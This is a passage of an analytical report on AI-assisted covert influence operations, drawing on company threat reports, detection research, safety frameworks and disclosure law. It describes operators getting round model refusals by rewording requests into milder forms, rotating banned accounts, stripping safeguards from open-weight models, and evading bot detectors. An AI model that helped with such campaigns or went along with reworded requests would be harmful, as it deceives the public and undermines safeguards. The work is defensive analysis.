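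Three Iranian state-aligned bodies used Claude to produce manuals, persona systems and lists of targets, work that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. One of them ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. It paid to spread the material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the three together as Category Three.

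OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also invented personas, some presented as Chinese immigrants to the United States, to encourage an influencer who was criticising the country. As with the false journalists, the operators directed these personas at someone who already had an audience.

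### Agents that ran the accounts

In September 2026 The New York Times reported on operations in which AI agents ran fake accounts themselves. State-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms built the agents with Chinese open-weight models, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating the message.

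IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that discussed the coming Israeli elections. Some of the posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

The company denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but he said they were not very successful.

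The accounts' purpose remains unclear, because posting on both sides would make sense both for a test and for a firm that hoped to serve several clients. Even if Sellek's explanation is true, a thousand invented people took part in a real election debate. Like the Reddit users in the Zurich study, the people who met them had not agreed to an experiment.

Nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye paid for were useless to it, a much larger obstacle than the price of generating text. The agents that opened their own accounts did not need to buy any, but published reports don't establish how many of those accounts lasted, or whether the agents kept memories and adapted to replies, as the definition of a swarm requires.

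Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a similar for-hire network based in Israel, without naming the company. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators had connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote comments that fitted each post. In a method the operators called "Mother-Child", many small accounts commented on a main account's posts so that the platform would show those posts to more people. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in several countries, including France before its 2026 municipal elections.

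These comments therefore had to influence a ranking system first. Human readers might take a busy comment section as a sign of support, but the child accounts did not have to argue with anyone.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that were leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. The documents suggest that GoLaxy used generative AI, including a DeepSeek model, to study people's social media profiles and create personas for use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also describe content that adapts in real time and avoids detection, but they are better evidence of what the company was trying to build than of what worked.

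Sustained conversation with a chosen person is rare in these reports, although it is the use for which the persuasion trials provide the best evidence. Apart from the cloned activist, the clearest case comes from Anthropic's work on surveillance. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on what to write next. The operator offered money for information about the units.

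Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted, though such an operation needs only one person to say yes.

### Where the audiences came from

Meta found that every covert network it described in August 2026 used some form of generative AI, so AI use cannot explain why some had large followings and others had almost none.

Meta uses one of the networks, which promoted the Burke Institute, to illustrate "full-stack synthetic personas", which are invented people with AI-generated photographs, biographies, research and videos in which they speak to the camera. The network's operators spent around $6,400 on advertising. About 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, which works out to about $16 per follower if nobody followed both.

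A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, spent around $21,400 and had about 189,600 followers, or 11 cents per follower. It posed as a collection of local pages in France and several African countries. It attracted real people with advertisements that were patriotic but non-political, then put political posts into their feeds. The network with the more elaborate invented people spent more than a hundred times as much per follower, though the comparison is rough because advertisements can serve purposes other than gaining followers.

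Invented individuals can attract followers, however. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports from the same Meta disclosure that about 79,400 accounts followed 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, an average of about 2,600 each. The Iranian accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and posted memes. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Israeli network's Instagram accounts. Neither figure shows how many followers were real or how many read the posts, and a network that posts fake comments might also use fake followers.

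The operations that AI companies rated can be set side by side:

| Operation | Main use of the AI | Category | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Writing posts | One | No reach beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
| French news sites | Writing articles | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Malaysian platform | Building software to manage accounts | Two | Unverified figures, inflated by design |
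| Cloned activist and related accounts | Conversation, profiling and propaganda | Two | Real contacts, number deceived unknown |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Writing stories in batches | Three | Several channels, no confirmed wider audience |
| Iranian state bodies | Planning, personas and content | Three | Spread by sympathetic channels |
| UAE-linked network | Planning, reports and testimony | Three | Several platforms, effect at the UN unconfirmed |
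| Burke Institute | Writing promotional posts | Three (low end) | Few views, larger Telegram channels |
| Central African radio | Writing scripts and managing staff | Four | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Dark Clark | Writing internal reports | Five | Coverage that the operators themselves reported |

The two operations with the highest ratings got their audience or credibility from outside the model, one from a radio station and the other from researchers who did honest work for a dishonest employer. Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, had made a similar point in May 2024, when the company reported on its first group of influence operations. According to Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI could increase output and improve translation but did not help with the main problem of getting the content in front of people in a credible way.

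Anthropic also found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest authentic reach came through state radio and television. It bases the second finding on the type of channel that carried the content, and gives no listening figures for Radio Lengo Songo. The only specific count it gives for matched state-media text is about 2,000 views, for that Telegram post. A daily broadcast very probably reaches more people than a new website, but it is unknown how many listeners heard the parts Claude wrote or were persuaded by them.

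DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question. The cases support both points. Production is easy to document because companies can count the articles and accounts. None of these investigations measured persuasion, because none surveyed people before and after they saw the material, as Eady and colleagues did for the Russian operation of 2016.

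An operation that has power, or influences those who do, can do harm without changing public opinion. The operator in Bangui could help get local journalists dismissed, and the testimony for the UN was an attempt to influence a body that investigates governments.

### What the companies cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from firms reporting on their own customers or users, and each sees only part of an operation. A model company sees prompts but, as Anthropic says of itself, cannot follow an operation once it goes live. Social media companies can see the accounts, but usually not the instructions behind them. OpenAI's models did not write the Burke Institute's articles or country reports, so ChatGPT's logs alone would have shown only a modest campaign of promotional posts. The description of Dark Clark as mostly using AI for paperwork may also be incomplete, because OpenAI would not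 have seen text the operators wrote with another company's model.

Operators move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the example of an influence operation that Anthropic exposed that year, which was linked to the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Adding up the companies' cases can therefore count one actor twice and miss anything the actor did elsewhere.

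Failed operations may also be easier to catch. Suppose 90 of 100 operations are clumsy and reach almost nobody, and the other 10 are skilled and reach many people. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilled ones, they will report 46 operations, of which one, or about 2%, reached many people, compared with 10% of all 100 operations.

The bias could instead favor large campaigns, because a campaign that reaches millions also attracts journalists and researchers. If a company bans an operation before it has an audience, its low rating is a result of the ban and does not show that the operation would have failed.

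Operations that use open-weight models leave no prompts with a model company, so they come to light in other ways. The Times investigation drew on US officials and cybersecurity experts, and GoLaxy became known through a leak. Researchers at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats to civil society, uncovered more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) reproduces their findings that the network was probably Israeli and that its activity was at least partly timed to match Israel's military campaign in June 2025. None of these ways of finding operations is systematic, so the least is known about the most autonomous operations in this section. The companies' reports are not evidence that such operations are rare.

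Brandt argues that AI companies should report on such operations as routinely as social media companies now do. Regular reports would give outsiders a longer record and more leads, though they would cover only the operations each company had caught.

### A count from outside the AI companies

Two Six Technologies, a US national security contractor, measured propaganda on X without relying on what AI companies catch. It trained software to find inauthentic accounts that promoted Russia or China, and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The resulting report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026), states that the accounts cut their posting by half. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no large increase. If the effort of writing text had been the main constraint on propaganda, the number of posts should have risen sharply as language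 models reduced that effort.

The content changed more than the volume. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with the help of AI translation. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep.

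The typical inauthentic account received only one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year an average of about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 responses per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of those responses came from other fake accounts, though many were real. In 2026, 72% of the popular accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% across all the inauthentic accounts, most of which passed on other people's material.

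The concentration resembles that of the Russian operation in 2016, in which a small share of accounts supplied most of the posts people saw. An average for the whole network would hide the few accounts that matter, and operators with 15 successful personas might reasonably consider the thousands of others inexpensive support for them.

Two Six's findings are consistent with the cases of mass production. Its count was not designed to include the nearly 9,000 articles the French agency wrote for its own websites, or the Malaysian platform, which dealt with domestic politics. Its conclusion that operators are not widely using agents to open accounts applies to pro-Russian and pro-Chinese activity on X, whereas the Times investigation covered more platforms and other countries. Both could be right if using agents this way is new and still uncommon.

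A more serious difficulty is that Two Six may miss accounts that AI makes behave like ordinary people, which would make an operation look smaller than it is. The company counts an account as inauthentic if it shows signs of automation or appears to misrepresent who runs it. In tests, its software found 83% of the inauthentic accounts, and its average precision was 86%, meaning that about 14 in every 100 accounts it flagged were not inauthentic. Both figures depend on the accounts the company already knew how to label.

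Two Six also leaves out accounts set up to push a single narrative, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. A persona that posted for years about schools and house prices in Ohio, and then about a local election, would not appear in its figures.

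## Detection and refusal by AI companies and platforms

Four things can stop an operation that uses a commercial model from influencing people: the model may refuse the work, the company that runs the model may ban the operator, the platform may find the fake accounts, and readers may discount the posts if warned. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid the ban and can usually avoid refusals too.

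### What models refuse

Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political debate, or misleading information about voting, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). OpenAI goes further in one respect, since its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, which could affect even campaigns that disclose who runs them.

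Anthropic tested two models on 300 requests that broke its election rules and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations where someone built up an influence operation step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

A 6% failure rate matters more when the operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

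1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

The real figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse similar ones. But an operator who finds wording the model accepts can reuse it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators often responded to a refusal by asking for something milder. The operator in Bangui wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to stories citing anonymous sources. The company behind the Malaysian platform negotiated tamer wording after Claude identified one of its dossiers as political defamation. In the Syrian recruitment case, Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas but still helped with the conversations.

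These refusals kept out some of the worst material but didn't end the operations. They don't show how often refusal works, because an operator who gave up after the first refusal would probably never have appeared in Anthropic's report.

Misuse is hard to catch partly because most of the requested work looks ordinary. The Kenyan operator asked for 50 short posts on a theme, and a model that refused such requests would also turn away honest campaigns and marketing firms. The posts become deceptive when fake accounts publish them, and the model may have no information about that. But missing context doesn't explain every failure, since the people who cloned the Iranian activist told Claude outright that it was now the activist.

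Before launching Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign on their own. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic assessed in July 2026, cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison, but that result covers all kinds of misuse, not just influence campaigns.

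### What a ban achieves

A company can see patterns across hundreds of conversations that no single request reveals. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations and a team to investigate them. Its own detection and investigations uncovered seven of the nine influence operations in its September report. It found the other two through outside tips. The All Eyes on Wagner project pointed it to the operator in Bangui, and a warning from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform led it to the Kenyan posts.

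A banned operator can often get a new account. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Users in Iran, where Anthropic blocks access, registered using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to come back, so it has built detectors for the operation's habits, which are harder to change than an account.

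Some users don't need their own account. Criminals described in the same report carried out attacks for about three weeks with an access key stolen from another company. Cutting off the key would have stopped them but also interrupted that company's service.

None of the influence operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. An operator who can manage with a smaller model has many alternatives after a ban, so bans are more effective when companies warn each other.

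### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework tracked four areas: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area.

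The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement which of these tests persuasion fails. Persuasion probably passes the measurability test, since trials with thousands of people have measured it. It more likely fails the last test, because the effect of a conversation builds slowly across a population and mostly fades within months. But voters cannot easily undo an election after their opinions return to what they were.

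OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations into misuse. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it still studies but does not formally track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

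OpenAI has since brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists this as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. The other three risks have tiers that describe increasingly dangerous abilities, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing beforehand. The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, are a poor fit for a slow campaign to change opinions. OpenAI's older framework, which leaves out persuasion, "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

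Google, by contrast, announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests for manipulation that it has used on models including Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the level exploratory and argues against costlier protection from theft for models that reach it, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

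Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not for persuasion. A second Anthropic framework does assess manipulation, according to the company's page on its voluntary commitments. Anthropic introduced that framework in December 2025 to comply with a Californian law, and did not list manipulation as a risk at the time.

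OpenAI's preference for monitoring fits the documented operations fairly well. A persuasion test before release would not have predicted which operations found an audience, because that depended on radio stations, editors and recruits. Schroeder and colleagues still want leading developers to submit their models to standard persuasion tests. A company can both test and monitor, but it cannot monitor some models after release.

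### Why open-weight models escape

Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot see their prompts and has no accounts to ban. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training. However, anyone with the weights can train it further, and Google DeepMind's framework acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguard. Anthropic's test without safeguards gives an idea of what a comparably capable open model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

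When an operator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host can inspect the traffic and close the account. An operator who runs the model on their own hardware avoids these controls. The hardware needed for persuasion need not be expensive, since the small Llama model that matched an early GPT-4o in the British trials fits on a laptop.

The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release, when it can still change the model or keep the weights private. This makes early persuasion tests more useful for open-weight models than for the hosted models OpenAI has in mind.

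Open-weight models can also weaken the case for safeguards on other models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptably safe, it may consider whether another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, since Google's release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

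### Text, behaviour and coordination

A platform can look for fake accounts no matter which model wrote their posts. It can examine what an account writes, how it behaves, and what it has in common with other accounts.

Language models have weakened the first method most. Searches for repeated text fail when every post is different, and Wei and colleagues describe attacks that reword a false claim, without changing its meaning, until a detector no longer recognises it.

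Software for detecting AI writing can work well on long documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Almost any flag on these essays had to be a mistake, and both detectors flagged very few. GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted essays it labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI. Detectors also have much less text to judge in a social media post than in an essay.

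General-purpose models can also detect AI-generated text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), 15 models classified 1,000 human texts and the output of all 15. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct rarely mislabeled human text but missed much of the AI text, while GPT-4o missed little AI text but often mislabeled human text. Most of the newest models made few errors of either kind.

Detecting AI text does not reliably identify fake people, because many real people use a model to polish their posts and paid trolls can still write a fake persona's posts by hand.

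An account's behaviour includes when it posts, how old it is and how its activity has changed. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* compares three versions of a detector on 730 accounts that it had not seen in training:

| Evidence used | Bots missed | Real users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 32.2% | 13.0% |
| Behaviour | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| Both | 10.2% | 2.2% |

Behaviour was far more informative than content, and using both was only slightly better than using behaviour alone. Wang and Lin's detector also combines the two, and it outperformed 11 open-source detectors on two collections of LLM-driven accounts. Those collections date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on accounts that run on current models.

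Asking a language model to judge accounts without training it for the task has worked less well. La Gatta and colleagues (2026) tried this on three older collections of bots in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. This method found 46–62% of the bots, and 58–74% of the accounts it flagged were bots. The researchers used open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and newer models might do much better.

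Coordination is the hardest of the three to disguise, because personas have to comment in the same discussions to look like a crowd. Suppose a site has 1,000 discussions a day and each account comments in ten of them, chosen at random. The chance that any two accounts share five or more discussions in a day is about 1 in 130 million. Among 100,000 accounts, which form about 5 billion pairs, roughly 38 pairs would do so by chance on a given day, but hardly any of those pairs would do so again the next day. Thirty accounts that repeatedly comment in the same discussions will therefore stand out, even if their writing styles differ.

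An operator can make coordination harder to find by spreading its personas out. Unlike rewording their messages, this also keeps the personas from looking like a majority, because they seldom appear together.

Shared equipment can also expose an operation. The French agency's roughly 70 fake news sites ran from a single hosting setup, and most of the accounts that promoted them appeared within the same two months. More varied articles would not have hidden either fact.

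The weakness of this method is that real people don't choose discussions at random. Members of a trade union or fans of a singer may arrive together, share the same links and repeat the same slogans. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in such bursts and that attackers could train swarms to imitate them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes when most accounts are real. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real users. It would flag 950 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones.

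Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

Wrong flags: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 1,980) ≈ 32%

The detector classifies 98% of accounts correctly, but about two-thirds of those it flags are real because real users outnumber fake ones 99 to 1. Catching every fake account would raise the share of correct flags to only 34%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of real users instead of 2% would raise the share of correct flags to 91%.

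These assumptions are close to what the best detector in the table achieved. In that test, 43% of the accounts were bots, and 97% of the detector's flags were correct. With the same error rates on the imaginary platform, only about 30% of its flags would be correct. For the version that used content alone, the share of correct flags would drop from 80% to 5%. A high score on a test set with many bots is therefore a poor guide to how many real people a platform would wrongly flag. Wei and colleagues make a related point when they call for evaluations that go beyond fixed accuracy scores and account for limited resources.

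A second test with the same error rates would leave about 903 fake accounts and 40 real ones flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. They probably would be related, since both tests might flag a real person who posts at odd hours in a second language. Investigating groups of linked accounts is a better use of staff, because evidence that one operator controls 300 accounts settles 300 cases at once.

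The right response also depends on how certain the platform is. If a flag is wrong, asking the user to confirm a phone number does much less damage than deleting ten years of their posts. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with false positives.

### Proposals for stronger defences

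Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to any detector, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. Their first line of defence is continuous monitoring of live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits. Such a detector checks whether accounts are independent rather than whether their posts are true, so nobody has to rule on contested facts.

Detecting coordinated accounts could restrict legitimate speech, because real protesters coordinate too. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules could let governments punish selected platforms, make biased enforcement decisions, or hold back decentralised networks. Domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation and may not want effective rules. Public audits would help most if they checked a random sample of accounts and published how many real users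 were wrongly flagged as fake. Otherwise a platform could appear vigilant by flagging more people.

Platforms have reasons not to act against fake accounts, which raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Users who can't recognise these accounts also can't leave in protest. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose financial pressure. Platforms would earn nothing from content that malicious swarms spread, would discount fake engagement when ranking posts, and would publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that did not comply. That last penalty would probably work, but it would give the few companies that run app stores much power over public debate.

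They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms on an artificial copy of a platform, because investigators can otherwise learn only from the operations they have caught. However, a detector could learn the quirks of the simulation, and simulated people tend to be caricatures. La Gatta and colleagues reduce this problem by testing detectors on campaigns that were not in their training data.

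Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably came from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let users hide or demote them. The scoring would run on the user's own device to protect privacy. Letting users choose is less intrusive than deleting posts, but people whose accounts were mislabelled would still lose some of their audience. At the error rates in the example, most labelled accounts would belong to real people, so a shield should label only the clearest cases. The team also wants to pool users' feedback as an early warning system, but admits that swarms could corrupt it by reporting their opponents and approving their own propaganda.

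Schroeder and colleagues consider their riskiest proposal to be answering swarms with AI agents that openly identify themselves and spread accurate information. A government could use such agents to drown out dissent or help those in office. They would allow the agents only under independent oversight, with public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and only where someone has verified an attack, although they also see a role for warning communities in advance. Labeling the agents as AI might not make them much less persuasive, since Claude's claim to be human made no measurable difference in Chen and colleagues' trial. Finding an audience would be harder, because honest agents could not impersonate locals or stir up outrage, which often spreads best.

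The proposal with the fewest drawbacks is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. It would study whole operations, so it would not have to judge thousands of individual users. It could also combine AI companies' data on prompts with platforms' data on accounts, which now happens mainly when one company chooses to alert another. But the observatory would depend on the same companies for much of its data, and a platform that sells advertising has little reason to reveal how many of its users are fake.

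## Disclosure rules, content labels and proof of personhood

Detectors infer what an account is from the traces it leaves. Governments and companies have also tried safeguards in which someone declares or proves it. These can establish that a speaker is a machine, that AI made a piece of content, or that an account belongs to a real person, and each addresses a different deception.

| What the safeguard establishes | The deception it addresses | What it leaves open |
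|---|---|---|
| This speaker is a machine | A chatbot that passes for a human | An openly artificial speaker that hides who pays for it |
| AI made this content | A fake recording, or machine-written text that passes for human work | A lie that somebody typed by hand |
| This account belongs to a real person | One operator posing as a crowd | A real person who lies, or who lets a model write everything |

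A notice that a machine was writing would have exposed the false trauma counsellor in the Zurich experiment. A label on her comments would have been more ambiguous, because a real counsellor who used a model to tidy up her English might have the same label. Proof of personhood could even have helped the deception, because one of the researchers who controlled the accounts could have obtained a "verified human" badge for the counsellor. They would, however, have struggled to get badges for all 34 accounts.

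### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers AI systems that talk to people and content made with AI. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds providers, who develop an AI system and market it or use it under their own name, and deployers, who use one for anything other than private purposes.

Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. Legislators delayed this one duty for systems that were on the market before August 2026, giving their providers until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The delay came in an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The whole article is now in force.

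Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is the most important provision for covert personas. Providers must design AI systems that talk directly with people to make clear, no later than the first contact, that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include social media bots in this duty and reject notices that appear only in the terms and conditions. They also expect agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. That would cover a chatbot that admits to being an AI but hides that a government ministry is behind it. However, Article 50(1) mentions only disclosure that the system is an AI, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the duty more narrowly.

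An operator can avoid this notice rule by having a person properly review each draft and send it as the main party to the conversation. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, so a commenter who approves several hundred drafts an hour should not qualify, though it would be difficult to prove how carefully the commenter read them.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to put a visible label on deepfakes, and on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed its substance, and at least checked the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, which a covert operation could not provide without revealing who runs it. The French agency that published articles under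 the names of invented journalists would have to label them today. A regulator could also enforce the rule against the agency, since it does business in France.

Under the AI Act, individuals acting in a purely personal capacity have no labelling duty, even when they post deepfakes on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no such duty either, although the Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce risks of this kind. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a machine from a human in spoken conversation, so a team that repeated the Zurich experiment in the EU could argue that the AI Act did not require it to disclose its use of AI. Research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

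The Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, and to deployers outside the EU who foresee that use. A firm in Moscow or Tel Aviv that aims personas at French voters therefore has the same duties as one in Paris. This holds even if the firm builds the personas on an open-weight model, because whoever turns the model into a working system becomes a provider. But a developer that releases only the model has no duty under Article 50, which leaves the responsibility with the person who has the least reason to comply. Authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but they first have to find out who runs the accounts.

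The Act also bans some manipulation outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, dates the ban in Article 5 to 2 February 2025. It applies when

1. someone markets or uses an AI system;
2. the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. these aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
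4. the result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The EU's strongest prohibition is a better fit for fraud than for covert political persuasion. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. A persona that changes someone's view of a tax is probably not covered, because the main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The guidelines mention wider harm to society only as something that may make these harms worse.

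### Rules in the United States, China and Denmark

California has had a law against undeclared bots since July 2019. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it bans using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person.

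Each of those conditions gives operators a way to avoid the law. The law may not cover a persona that argues about immigration when no vote is coming, or one that cites correct figures under a false name, because the second deceives people about the speaker and not the content. An operator who approves every post can argue that the account is not a bot. The California Legislature's text also limits the law to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, which excludes a town's discussion forum.

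California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed several of these gaps. According to a State Assembly analysis, it would have required a bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when someone asked whether it was human. A committee shelved the bill that August.

A newer California law, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer a free tool that detects them. It does not cover text. According to Ungovr, a tracker of AI rules, the law's start was postponed to 2 August 2026, and an amendment that adds duties for platforms takes effect on 1 January 2027.

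US federal rules deal with narrower cases, and none of the following covers an invented citizen who argues in writing. After a cloned voice of Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters in January 2024 not to vote in the state's primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so callers need consent. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule for AI in campaign advertising, taking the position that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applies whatever technology someone uses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

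More than half of US states had passed laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025, typically banning them or requiring a label in the period before an election. Courts have been sceptical of these laws. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez struck down two Californian laws in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with a cloned voice. The first law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The second restricted the distribution of such content, and he found that it violated the right to free speech. In an earlier ruling he had noted that the label required by the second law would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

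China's labelling rules go further. Since September 2025, they have required AI services to add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, including text, and hidden labels to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark posts as AI-generated or suspected to be. Users can still request unlabelled output if they accept responsibility for it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

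In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The bill made exceptions for parody and satire and was to take effect on 31 March 2026. Tennessee has protected voices as well as names and images since July 2024. Such laws give the person imitated their own legal claim, which a label does not. But a right over face and voice would not have helped the Iranian activist, because the copy of him on Telegram imitated his writing and his friendships.

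Suppose that a persona run from abroad posts political comments in text, and that no human reviews them. The rules apply to it as follows:

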